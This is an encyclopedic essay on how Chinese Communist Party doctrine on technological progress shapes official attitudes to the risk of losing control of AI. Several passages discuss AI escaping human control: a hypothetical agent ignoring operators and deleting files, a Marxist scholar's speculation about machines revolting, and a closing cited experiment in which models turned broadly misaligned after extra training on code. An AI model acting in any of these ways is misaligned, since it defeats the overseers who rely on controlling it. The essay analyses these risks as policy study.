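# Chinese Communist Party doctrine on technological progress and the risk of losing control of AI

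## What the Party teaches about science, progress and national strength

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and its official ideology is Marxism-Leninism. The Party interprets this to mean that history moves forward as societies increase their power to produce, above all through science and technology. Its leaders add that the same growth will restore China's place in the world after a century of defeats. Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary, applied this view to AI in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He placed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and credited each of those three with a leap in economic and social development. Yet he also asked how people are to get along with "thinking machines", wanted AI "always under human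 control" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Leaders do not usually speak this way about a technology they see as driving history. Observers disagree about how the two attitudes fit together. Some think the doctrine makes it hard for officials to voice a fear of runaway AI, others think it has a ready place for that fear, and others think ideology has very little influence here.

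### Marx's preface and Cohen's two theses

The vocabulary goes back to about a page of Karl Marx's preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, dated January 1859, in which he summed up the guiding principle of his studies. The first of its two main terms, productive forces, means the labour, tools, materials and knowledge with which a society produces. The second, relations of production, means the relations people enter into in order to produce, such as who owns the mill and who works in it for a wage. In legal terms, Marx wrote, these are property relations. Together these relations make up the economic structure of a society, and a "superstructure" of law, politics and ideas rests on that structure.

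At first, the relations of production help the productive forces grow. Eventually they hold that growth back and become what Marx called "fetters". An era of social revolution then begins, and the superstructure changes along with its economic foundation. Marx added that mankind sets itself only tasks it can solve, because a problem arises only when the material means of solving it exist or are developing. He was writing about social revolution, not dangerous technology, but if his claim is taken as a general truth, it rules out a danger that arrives before the means of dealing with it.

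Marx left much of his argument imprecise. Sayer's *The Violence of Abstraction* (1987) pointed out that the preface never defines productive forces. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the argument much more precise in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), and Left Voice, a socialist publication, quotes the two claims he reduced it to. The development thesis is that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history. The primacy thesis is that their level of development explains what a society's production relations are like.

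Relations of production also affect productive forces, which seems to count against the second claim. A patent law can speed up invention, for example, and a guild can stop it. Cohen answered with a functional explanation, in which a society has the relations it has because, at its stage of development, relations of that kind would help its forces grow. That fact about the society is already true before the growth happens, so the explanation doesn't require an effect to come before its cause.

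Many Marxists reject this view. Left Voice's critic calls it technological determinism, or more precisely fatalism. Levine and Wright, in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, observed that the liveliest currents of Western Marxism had in effect given up the preface's view by the time Cohen revived it. So a ruling party can be Marxist without putting the growth of productive forces first, as China's was for much of Mao Zedong's rule.

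### "Those who fall behind get beaten"

Cohen's theses concern humanity in general and don't explain why any particular country should hurry. Stalin (1931) gave a reason in *The Tasks of Business Executives*, telling Soviet industrial managers that industrialisation must not slow down because "those who fall behind get beaten". He listed Russia's conquerors, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese barons, and blamed every defeat on backwardness. He said the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up within ten years or be crushed.

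The Chinese version is *luohou jiu yao aida*, "the backward get beaten". The Nitrosworld wiki entry *Backwardness brings on beatings by others* traces it to Stalin's speech. Xi (2012) used the phrase in *Achieving Rejuvenation Is the Dream of the Chinese People*, a speech he gave two weeks after becoming Party leader. The official English translation softens it a little: "backwardness left us vulnerable to attack, whereas only development makes us strong".

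The wording may have come from Stalin, but the idea already existed in China. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin, a China scholar at Yale, cites Kang Youwei, a late Qing reformer who had travelled widely in Europe and the United States. Kang concluded that Europe's strength came from material power, not philosophy, and he wanted the state to send students abroad to acquire it.

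Chinese schoolbooks and officials call the period that taught this lesson the century of humiliation, usually dated from the start of the First Opium War in 1840 to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. China lost wars to European powers and then to Japan, gave up territory and control of its markets and currency, and had to pay large indemnities. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Century of National Humiliation* describes this history as one of the Party's most emotionally powerful sources of legitimacy. The emphasis is partly a product of policy. Official media began amplifying the story in the early 1990s, according to SCCEI's *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, a Stanford research brief. The study it summarises, by Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao, found that the story affected respondents' opinions, except among those with a college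 degree.

Not every Chinese historian accepts the moral either. Zhu Weizheng, whom the encyclopedia entry cites, blamed the late Qing's defeats on backward political institutions, which would suggest political reform as the remedy instead.

### Deng's slogans and Xi's rejuvenation

During the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976), Mao's campaign against supposed class enemies, schools and universities closed and scientists were persecuted. According to their opponents, the radicals around Mao whom the Party later named the Gang of Four held that modernising China would restore capitalism. Deng (1978), in *Speech At the Opening Ceremony of the National Conference On Science*, set out to reverse this with an argument from Marx. He reasoned that productive forces consist of the means of production and labour power, that tools embody the science of their day, and that a worker's skill is partly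 scientific knowledge. He concluded that science and technology are part of the productive forces, and that those who do scientific work under socialism belong to the working class.

Deng Xiaoping's speech gave scientists who had been politically suspect the status of workers, and he told them to spend at least five-sixths of their working time on their profession. He called science "the key" to his four modernizations, which covered agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology. Abigail Coplin of Vassar College, in DigiChina's *Xi's Science and Technology Speech Echoes and Updates Deng Xiaoping*, reads the speech as both an offer to the scientists and a new basis for the party-state's claim to rule.

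Ten years later, Deng (1988) said in *Science and Technology Constitute A Primary Productive Force* that Marx had been right to count science among the productive forces but that his statement now seemed "incomplete". The Chinese word translated as "primary" is *diyi*, "first", so Deng was now ranking science above the other productive forces. He also demanded more money for research and education, even if that slowed progress in other fields, and better pay for intellectuals.

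Xi has tied this programme to national rejuvenation, which means restoring China to wealth, strength and standing. In *A Great Advance Towards National Rejuvenation*, Xi (2020) called rejuvenation the one purpose of everything the Party had done in a hundred years. He said China fell behind because foreign invasion and corrupt feudal rule made it miss the industrial revolution, and he recalled Mao's 1956 warning that China would deserve to be "scoured from the earth" if it failed to catch up. The Party aims to achieve basic modernization by 2035 and build a "great modern socialist country" by the middle of the century. Since 2023 Xi has used the term "new quality productive forces" for growth driven by advanced technology, including AI, and the state has set matching plans and targets.

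*Xi Jinping and the Unsettling Logic of Marxist History*, a commentary in India's World, points out a problem with the theory. If new productive forces eventually break the political order around them, AI should threaten the Party's own rule. The commentary reports three replies from Party theorists: that the Party can steer history, that China's system has already adapted, and that the relations in need of reform are those inside firms. All three leave the Party in charge, which may help explain why its leaders speak so readily of control.

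"Marxist developmentalism" is an analyst's label for the reading of Marxism that makes developing the productive forces, chiefly through science and technology, the Party's first task. The Party itself speaks of Marxism-Leninism and "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Bequelin comes close to the label when he describes official Chinese language about AI as "developmental and civilizational". In *The World According to Xi Jinping* (Foreign Affairs, 2022), Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, prefers "Marxist nationalism". His term is a useful corrective because he expected Xi's tighter Party control over private business to reduce growth. If he was right, the Party does not always put development first.

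### How doctrine travels

A Central Committee decision has more political authority than a professor's article, but readers new to Chinese politics can easily give them the same weight. The table lists the main kinds of text roughly in descending order of authority.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress report | The Party's national congress, every five years | The 2017 report, on "unbalanced and inadequate development" |
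| Central Committee decision, often from a plenum (full meeting) | The Party's top few hundred leaders | The 2013 decision on the role of the market |
| Remarks at a study session | Xi, to the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership | A January 2026 session on future technologies |
| Article in *Qiushi* | The Central Committee's journal of theory | Xi's June 2024 speech on science, reprinted in April 2025 |
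| National plan | The State Council, China's cabinet | The 2017 plan for developing AI |
| Regulation | Ministries and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms |
| Expert principles and journal articles | Advisory committees and academics | The 2021 ethical norms for AI |

A Party congress report has political authority but does not legally bind companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, can require a company to register its algorithms. Party policy usually comes first, and binding rules follow. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that a Central Committee outline of December 2020 was the first Party policy document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC had published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms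 by August 2021 and a final one by the end of that year.

Ideas also move up the hierarchy. A 2021 draft on research ethics from the Ministry of Science and Technology became a joint document of the Central Committee and the State Council within a year. Even companies can influence official vocabulary. Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a politically harmless substitute for "deepfakes", and the regulators adopted the term.

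Some of these texts reach outsiders late or in part. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi's richest remarks on AI before July 2026 came at Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. *Qiushi* often prints a speech long after its delivery. Xi delivered *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021) to scientists in May 2018, but the journal published it in March 2021, and its translators took the timing as a signal that the policy still stood. An academic article is much weaker evidence. It may float an idea for the leadership or express one scholar's opinion, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

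### Why a changed phrase matters

Officials and state media repeat fixed phrases, *tifa*, that the leadership has approved, so faithfully that a new word stands out. A good example is Deng's change from calling science and technology "part of" the productive forces to calling them the "first" productive force, although he had told a Party conference in 1981 to "dispense with theory". Rudd argues that Xi's more assertive foreign policy likewise followed shifts in his ideological language, and that readers of Party texts could have predicted it.

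Changes in the Party's wording don't always predict policy, as an example in Rudd's own essay shows. In 2013 the Central Committee promised the market "the decisive role" in allocating resources. The wording was clear and the source authoritative, but by 2015 the reforms had stalled, and state-owned firms went on to receive vast new investment. A changed phrase is better evidence of what the leadership wants officials to hear than of what will happen.

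With that caution, the Shanghai speech does contain something new. Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which Xi himself spoke of loss of control (*shikong*) specifically about AI. An advisory committee had written in 2021 that humans should keep control of AI, but that did not commit any senior leader to the position. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, in the same DigiChina forum, noted that safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks on AI, often in a catch-all sentence, whereas Xi gave the risks and an early-warning system a prominent position.

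### *Anquan* and existential risk

It is harder to say what Xi was warning about, partly because the common word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents, while "security" usually means protection from enemies. Sheehan points out that the "algorithm security self-assessment" Chinese companies must complete could equally be translated as a "safety" self-assessment. The official English version of the Shanghai speech uses the phrase "secure and controllable" for AI in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* might therefore be worried about a model that deceives its operators, a foreign hacker, or a chatbot that produces banned political content. The word "controllable" (*kekong*) doesn't clarify which is meant, since it can refer to political control or to a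 preference for domestic technology.

Existential risk is a narrower idea, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing power over its own future. Loss of control, in the sense of AI escaping effective human direction, is one way this might happen, but either can occur without the other. An AI agent that ignores its operators for an afternoon and deletes a company's files is out of control but doesn't threaten human survival, while an obedient system could threaten it by helping a government design a pandemic.

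## The view that the doctrine makes AI too important to fear

Some observers think the Party's account of progress leaves little room to fear AI for anyone who takes it seriously. They start from the claim that AI is the leading productive force of the age. The last time China missed an industrial revolution, in the nineteenth century, foreign powers subjugated it. The Party justifies its rule by promising growth and national rejuvenation, and it now counts on AI for both. On this view, officials hear a call to slow AI down as a call to let China fall behind and be subjugated again, whatever danger the caller has in mind.

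Official texts support the premises well, but the conclusion doesn't follow as easily, partly because it mixes up several reasons officials might fail to act on a danger.

### AI as the leading productive force

The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls AI a "new engine of economic development". It aimed to use AI to raise "society's productive forces" and national power, and so help achieve "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

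Xi took up the theme in October 2018, when he chaired a Politburo study session on AI. According to the state news agency's report, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), he said that AI had a "lead goose" effect, meaning that progress in AI would pull other industries along as a lead goose guides its flock. He expected a "comprehensive leap ahead in productivity".

When Xi began to speak of new quality productive forces in 2023, Party theorists had to explain where AI fitted in. Yang Xiujun, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, did so in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略* (2024), an article on Xi's statements about AI. Yang argued that AI upgrades labour, tools and materials: workers learn to cooperate with intelligent machines, tools become intelligent, and data and algorithms join the materials. She called AI the "ox's nose" of the new productive forces, meaning the part a farmer holds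 to lead the animal.

The State Council (2025) used still more openly Marxist language in its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, which instructed ministries and local governments to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. In the opening sentence, it promises "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and "profound transformations in the relations of production". Productive forces and relations of production are the two main terms of Marx's preface. The 2017 plan had mostly set targets for the AI industry, while AI Plus set targets for how widely people use the technology.

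| Deadline | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan | 2017 plan |
| 2025 | Core AI industry worth over 400 billion yuan | 2017 plan |
| 2027 | Smart devices and AI agents above 70% adoption | AI Plus |
| 2030 | Core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan | 2017 plan |
| 2030 | Smart devices and AI agents above 90% adoption | AI Plus |
| 2035 | China fully in a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" | AI Plus |

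Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, so they are among the systems that most worry people who fear losing control of AI. The State Council wants agents in use nearly everywhere within five years.

The 15th Five-Year Plan continues in the same direction. Its drafters undertake to "better adapt the relations of production to the productive forces", which turns Marx's theory of history into an administrative task (EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 references to AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute described AI as "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation".

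A few Chinese economists expect even more from AI. Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, describes their reasoning in Pearls and Irritations' *China’s AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*. In Marxist economics, only human labour creates value, so if robots reduce the labour needed for every product to almost nothing, goods become abundant and their exchange value collapses. The economists see this as the material basis for communism. Anyone who believes this would think that delaying AI delays the goal of the revolution. But Varoufakis calls these economists a minority, and one professor told him that most colleagues give only "lip service to Marxism".

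### The argument from falling behind

The fear of developing AI too slowly comes from the Party's account of the nineteenth century, in which Qing China missed the industrial revolution, and not just from the belief that AI will make a country rich. Yang adds that China pursued Western industry after the Opium Wars but still missed the age of electricity. By the time computers arrived, the People's Republic existed and had begun to "march towards science". AI belongs to a fourth industrial revolution, and Yang thinks China now has the economic strength to take part in it from the start.

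Xi made the same connection at the 2018 session. He called the speed of AI development a strategic question because it would affect whether China could seize the opportunities of a new industrial revolution. He made the comparison again at a meeting with ministers in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026).

openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*, an essay that first appeared in The Ideas Letter, gives the fullest account of how this history feels to Chinese people today. Its author visited Huawei's campus at Songshan Lake, 19 miles from the beach where the burning of opium in 1839 set off the Opium Wars. Middle-aged technology entrepreneurs there talked about going hungry as children and eating meat once a year. The author concludes that both state and society in China "feel that they can't afford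 to slow down". The author was also reminded of the opium trade when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

Rogier Creemers of Leiden University reached a similar conclusion from Chinese policy documents. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), a pair of commentaries by him and Arcesati, he wrote that China must catch up in advanced technology "or again face up to the much-maligned hegemony of the West". Zhou Hongyi, who co-founded the security company Qihoo 360 and sits on China's political advisory body, went further. According to the investment site Insider Monkey, he considers falling behind the biggest security risk in AI. On that view, slowing down for safety's sake makes no sense because the slower pace is itself the danger.

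### What a pause would cost the Party

Any country might worry about falling behind, but the Party also has to justify its rule without competing in elections. The openDemocracy essay describes an unspoken bargain since Deng's time, in which people accept fewer freedoms in return for rising living standards. A collapse in property prices and an ageing population have made the bargain harder to keep, and Beijing hopes that AI and robotics can replace some of the lost growth.

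The Five-Year Plan still calls economic development "our central task" and acknowledges that demand is weak. The State Council expects AI to give "strong support" to basic modernization by 2035, a deadline the Party has publicly promised to meet. If China paused AI for five years, its leaders would have to find the growth elsewhere or explain why they had missed the deadline.

The State Council has also told officials to build public support for AI. A short section of the 2017 plan on "public opinion guidance" tells them to publicise progress in AI until its healthy development becomes "a consensus in all of society". The AI Plus opinions end with a similar order to strengthen propaganda and build a "social consensus". An official who publicly proposed a pause would therefore be arguing against a consensus that the government had ordered ministries and provinces to create.

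### Acting when problems appear

Chinese regulation seems to follow from this doctrine. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in DigiChina's forum that the state often waits until problems are "highly visible" before it acts. It treated the early internet economy this way and has taken a similar approach to generative AI. The Five-Year Plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", under which regulators let innovation proceed and step in quickly once concrete risks emerge. This is nearly the opposite of precautionary regulation, which restricts a technology before anyone has proved it harmful, especially where the harm might be irreversible.

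Trigger-based regulation works well enough when the first accident is survivable. If a faulty robotaxi injures somebody, for example, the regulator can suspend the fleet until the company fixes the fault. But if the first serious failure were an AI system that nobody could shut down, the response would come too late. A government that relied on this method alone would be badly prepared for existential risk, even if all its officials accepted that the risk was real.

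The Party has restricted AI despite believing in its importance. The openDemocracy essay emphasizes not slowing down, but it also describes China as moving more cautiously than the United States. Developers must submit models to regulators for assessment before deployment, and experts it cites consider China's AI rules of the past four years the most burdensome in the world. Creemers calls risk management "a first priority", particularly where undesirable content or national security risks threaten the regime.

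The hurry is also largely about using AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the Five-Year Plan prioritizes broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, notes that the plan mentions general AI modestly, as something whose development pathways China should explore, and that the 2026 government work report did not mention it. The most dangerous systems may not be the ones that factories and hospitals need, so in principle China could limit the training of its most powerful models and still reach 90% adoption with ordinary ones.

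The leadership also wants frontier systems. The 2017 plan called for China to hold the "commanding heights" of AI technology, and the Five-Year Plan provides for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters. But the leadership's firmest deadlines are for adoption, so a limit on frontier training would break fewer of its promises than a general pause would.

### Why indispensable does not mean safe

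The premises about growth, history and legitimacy concern what China would lose without AI, not how likely AI is to escape control. A city that depends on one dam for its water has good reason to keep the dam, but also more reason than other cities to inspect it for cracks. Likewise, an official who thinks national rejuvenation depends on AI should be especially alarmed by the possibility of AI destroying the nation.

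Belief in rejuvenation does change the decision, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developing AI slowly adds 20 percentage points to the chance that foreign powers dominate China, while developing it quickly adds 5 points to the chance of human extinction. An official who compares only these two dangers will choose speed if he or she thinks foreign domination is more than a quarter as bad as extinction. An official raised on the century of humiliation may well think so. One who cares less about national standing may not, and would then choose to go slowly on the same estimates.

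But extinction would end China's rejuvenation too, so domination can't be the worse outcome. If the official believed that moving fast added more than 20 percentage points to the risk of extinction, slowing down would be the right choice however much they valued rejuvenation. The doctrine can make an official willing to run a larger risk, but it provides no estimate of how large the risk is.

The 20 points also assume that China slows down while the United States carries on. If both slowed together, China would have much less reason to expect domination, and the memory of the Opium Wars would no longer be an argument for speed. The argument about falling behind is therefore an argument against slowing down alone. Beijing might still reject a joint slowdown because it doubted that Washington would comply, but the obstacle would then be distrust of Washington, which doesn't depend on Marxism.

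The nineteenth century is also an incomplete guide because it gave the Qing no example of a country losing control of its own machines. The openDemocracy essay sums up the period's lesson as a choice between conquering technology and being conquered by the technology of others, which leaves out that possibility. A steam engine in Chinese hands would have stayed under its owner's control, but people disagree about whether AI will.

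Non-Marxist governments share the sense of urgency. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Chorzempa found similar language in the Five-Year Plan and the American AI Action Plan, including repeated calls in both to "accelerate". So an analyst can't infer the influence of Party doctrine from China's urgency alone. China does seem distinctive in combining the humiliation story with a ruling party that cannot lose an election and gives instructions on public opinion.

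### Unwilling to pay, reluctant to speak, or unconvinced

The claim that the doctrine makes AI too important to fear could mean that officials are unwilling to sacrifice other goals to avoid losing control of AI, reluctant to mention the danger, or unconvinced that it exists. Each of these would need a different remedy. Evidence of models deceiving their operators might persuade an official who doubts the danger, but it would do little to change the actions of one who already believes in it and has an adoption target to meet. An official who is only afraid to speak in public might act readily after a private briefing.

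The doctrine's most direct effect is an unwillingness to pay for safety. At a forum in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University professor and former president of Baidu, proposed that AI developers spend 10% of their funds on studying risk, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service. The State Council's AI Plus opinions set figures for adoption but no comparable figure for safety spending. Provincial officials can easily see that their superiors will be able to check the first but not the second.

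Still, the Party has accepted large costs when it wanted something other than growth. Chatbot companies have heavy obligations to prevent politically undesirable answers, which Creemers describes as a cost of doing business in China. The openDemocracy essay mentions the campaign against technology entrepreneurs during the Covid years, which the leadership justified as reducing inequality and curbing capital. Chinese labour arbitration authorities have also ruled that companies must retrain or reassign workers before replacing them with AI. In each case officials saw a threat to political control or social stability. They might accept such costs to prevent loss of control of AI too, if they came to see it as that kind of threat.

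Reluctance to speak is harder to measure, because silence can have many causes. One example comes from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the CAC. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a conference report that proposed international emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, including suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. Yet the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and never mentioned AI safety. The report's drafters plainly took the danger seriously, so their disbelief can't explain the silence. Whoever wrote the summaries may have thought the subject too sensitive, or just less important than the rest of the programme.

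Scientists have been much more direct. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Zeng Yi, who directs a centre on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI is an American research institute that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Another edition of the same document records that Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. So a researcher at a state academy can call for slowing down, at least in an international setting, though this does not show that a minister could.

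There is less evidence that the doctrine stops officials from believing in the danger. The openDemocracy essay cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents said they were excited about AI, but those respondents may also think it dangerous. Official texts have carried warnings from the beginning. The 2017 plan required AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and listed "robot alienation" among the problems for international study. Alienation is Marx's word for people's own creations coming to dominate them, but the plan did not define the term. Elsewhere it named employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one.

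The State Council's AI Plus opinions are narrower, listing only opaque decision-making, hallucinations and algorithmic bias as risks from models. The omission of anything worse could reflect disbelief, but it would also be expected in a document about putting AI into farms and hospitals. The Five-Year Plan, which followed seven months later, calls for risk management over the whole life of an AI system, with early warning and emergency response, but doesn't specify which emergencies.

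The doctrine might still encourage disbelief indirectly. People tend not to look hard for dangers when finding them would hurt their own interests, as it could for an official whose promotion depends on spreading AI. This explanation is plausible, but it would apply equally to an executive in San Francisco who owns shares in an AI company.

Yang comes closer to giving a reason not to believe that people could lose control of AI. She writes that the great majority of technological risks are man-made, and warns that capital, platforms or hostile forces could manipulate AI. A regulator who accepted this would watch companies and foreigners, and might overlook risks from the AI itself. But Yang bases her view on a separate Marxist claim, that machines are only tools and cannot have purposes of their own, rather than on AI's importance to growth or on China's defeats.

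## The Marxist argument that machines cannot rule people

Yang Xiujun's claim that machines are only tools belongs to a larger argument, which scholars at Chinese universities, mostly in schools of Marxism, have made in academic journals. They go further than saying that AI is too important to slow down. They think a machine could not rule over people at all, because ruling isn't something a machine can do. No single author sets the argument out as a list, but its steps are roughly these:

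1. A machine is human labour and knowledge in material form.
2. Such a thing has no ends of its own.
3. Only something with ends of its own can rule over people.
4. So where AI seems to rule people, its owners are really ruling them.
5. Socialism takes AI out of the hands of private owners, and so removes the danger.

An official who accepted all five steps of the argument would see no risk of AI takeover to weigh against the benefits of developing AI quickly. Journal articles show how a trained theorist can answer someone who asks whether AI might take over, but they are not evidence that any leader accepts the argument.

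### The architect, the bee and AlphaGo

Yuan Wei, who teaches at Sun Yat-sen University's School of Marxism, gives the clearest version of the argument in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021). He says that people who fear the worst from AI, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang, assume without argument that it is a kind of person, only more capable, so he first asks what AI is.

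Yuan's answer is that AI is an "objectification" of human powers, meaning that people have put their own knowledge and abilities into a thing. The idea comes from Marx, who described locomotives and telegraphs as "the power of knowledge, objectified" in his notebooks of 1857–58. Chen Junkun quotes the passage at length in *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence*. Yuan calls AI "Machine 2.0" because it can take over some mental labour, whereas earlier machines mainly took over physical labour.

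Yuan says AI lacks practice, the Marxist term for the conscious activity by which people change the world. Marx wrote in *Capital* that even the worst architect is better than the best bee in that he pictures the structure before he builds it. Yuan says AI has no such plan and either carries out instructions or "learns" within limits its designers set. He also denies that it can create anything new or know what it is doing. The program AlphaGo, for example, didn't know it was playing Go when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

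Yuan adds that AI has no needs, not even an animal's need for food and drink. He concludes that AI itself cannot surpass people in every respect, rule them or destroy them.

### Blaming the owner instead of the machine

Yuan thinks AI can be harmful, but he attributes the harm to what Marx called the capitalist application of machinery. Workers smashed the first factory machines, and Marx said they had to learn to distinguish the machine from capital's use of it. Xiao Feng (2019), in *Lessons from the View of Machinery in Capital for Understanding AI*, quotes Marx's explanation of the difference. A machine in itself shortens the time a job takes and makes the work lighter, but its capitalist application lengthens the working day and makes people work harder.

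A craftsman decides how fast his hand tool moves, but a factory worker has to keep up with a machine that other workers built. Marx called this alienation, or domination by one's own creations. Xiao sees the same reversal in digital platforms that collect users' data without paying for it and then use it to steer what those users buy. He compares people who fear AI today to the early workers who feared machines, and thinks both groups blame the technology for what its owners do with it.

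Yuan expects capitalist AI to put many people out of work and to let a rich minority upgrade their own bodies and control everyone else. He also expects capitalist states to combine AI with nuclear weapons, and he admits that humanity could then destroy itself. Under socialism, he expects much smaller risks, such as individuals using AI to attack one another in a dispute. He says these would be controllable and would not threaten human survival. He believes China's system has already dealt with the major risks of AI at their root.

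Wang Shuixing (2022), a professor at Jiangxi Normal University, is more dismissive in *Artificial Intelligence and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence*. Wang calls the singularity (the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence), the end of humanity and permanent mass unemployment seriously "counterfactual" risks. Wang writes that AI will end wage labour and the capitalist class that lives off it, but not humanity. Marx said that the hand mill gives a society with feudal lords and the steam mill a society with industrial capitalists. Wang adds that the "intelligent mill" will give socialism and communism, though only if people also change the social system.

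"Counterfactual" is an awkward word here because it can mean either that a risk is contrary to the facts or only that nobody has experienced it yet. Human extinction is counterfactual in the second sense, however probable it is. Wang's positive reasons for confidence are that history on the whole moves forward and that people who can create AI can also create institutions to govern it. The second reason resembles Marx's remark that mankind sets itself only tasks it can solve, and it has the same weakness, since the institutions might be created too late. Wang is less confident in the conclusion than in the rest of the article, and warns there that relying too much on immature AI could have grave and unpredictable consequences.

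Lan Yang, who teaches at Renmin University's School of Marxism, seeks a middle position in *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The article appeared in the last 2025 issue of *Studies on Marxism*, which also carried Wang's and Xiao's. (The unofficial English translation wrongly dates Xi's April 2025 study session on AI to 2015.) Lan rejects both the belief that technology can solve every problem and the "pessimistic theory of technological catastrophe", and compares giving up AI out of fear to refusing to eat in case one chokes. Lan argues that people should stay clear-headed, but that humanity is "fully capable of leading the process of technical development".

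### If machines did all the work

Some of these scholars have another reason to deny that AI could replace people. In an earlier article, *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence from Marx's Labour Theory of Value* (2021), Wang Shuixing warned that accepting that AI can completely replace human labour means denying the labour theory of value, and with it the foundation of classical Marxism.

In this theory, only human labour gives a commodity value, in proportion to the labour time society needs to produce it. Suppose a factory uses up 60 yuan worth of cloth and machinery, and pays 40 yuan in wages, to make a batch of shirts. Marx called the 60 yuan constant capital because its value passes into the shirts unchanged. He called the 40 yuan variable capital because workers can add more value than they receive in wages. If they add 80 yuan, the batch is worth 140 yuan and the owner keeps a surplus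 of 40 yuan.

Now suppose the owner replaces all the workers with an AI system that costs 40 yuan in wear. The whole 100 yuan is now constant capital, so the shirts are worth 100 yuan and there is no surplus. But the owner still expects a profit, and a Marxist has to explain where it comes from. *Rethinking Marx's Labour Theory of Value Under the Challenge of AI* (Yu Tianyu, 2025) considers two explanations. If the profit comes from selling the shirts for more than they are worth, this contradicts the assumption in Marx's account of surplus that commodities exchange at their values. If the AI system created the extra value, labour is not the only source of value.

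Yu, a professor at Jilin University, replies that workers have not really left, because people design, build and manage AI. Much of the labour has moved from the workshop to the laboratory. For a factory with no workers at all, Yu uses an argument from the third volume of *Capital*. Investors move their money to wherever profits are highest, and this competition evens out the rate of profit. If the automated factory and the ordinary one have each spent 100 yuan, and the ordinary one's workers have produced a surplus of 40, each owner ends up with a profit of 20, so the automated factory's profit comes from the surplus those workers produced.

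This reply, as Yu accepts, doesn't work if every factory is automated, because nobody is then producing a surplus for the owners to share. With no wage earners to buy the goods, owners could sell only to one another, and the capitalist economy would collapse. The labour theory of value would then no longer apply, since capital, wage labour and commodity value all belong to one stage of history. So a Marxist can admit that machines might one day do all the work without admitting that Marx was wrong about capitalism. Wang's warning exaggerates what is at stake, and in any case a claim isn't less likely to be true because it would undermine a theory.

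Wang's 2021 article also concedes that an AI able to replace human labour completely might well develop an anti-human "consciousness". Wang asks whether people would still dare to use such machines, which might unite in a revolution against human control. Wang's reassurance therefore depends heavily on AI never becoming that capable. Yu imagines an AI that surpasses human intelligence and no longer needs people for its own development, and asks whom it would serve. Yu considers capital and, in a future society, people in general, but not the possibility that it would serve neither.

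Marx's theory of value has little bearing on safety, because an AI system that runs a chemical plant can open the wrong valve whether or not it creates value in his sense.

### Can a machine have ends?

The premise that a machine is human knowledge in material form correctly describes where machines come from, but it doesn't settle how they will behave, since things people build, such as dams, sometimes fail.

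AI developers also understand less about what they have put into their systems than the makers of a steam engine do. They train a modern AI system on data and then test what it does. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, cite an experiment by the research group Truthful AI, University College London and others. The researchers gave models that seemed to share human values a little further training on computer code. The models then began to behave badly in general, not just when writing code. Their knowledge came from people, but nobody had intended that result.

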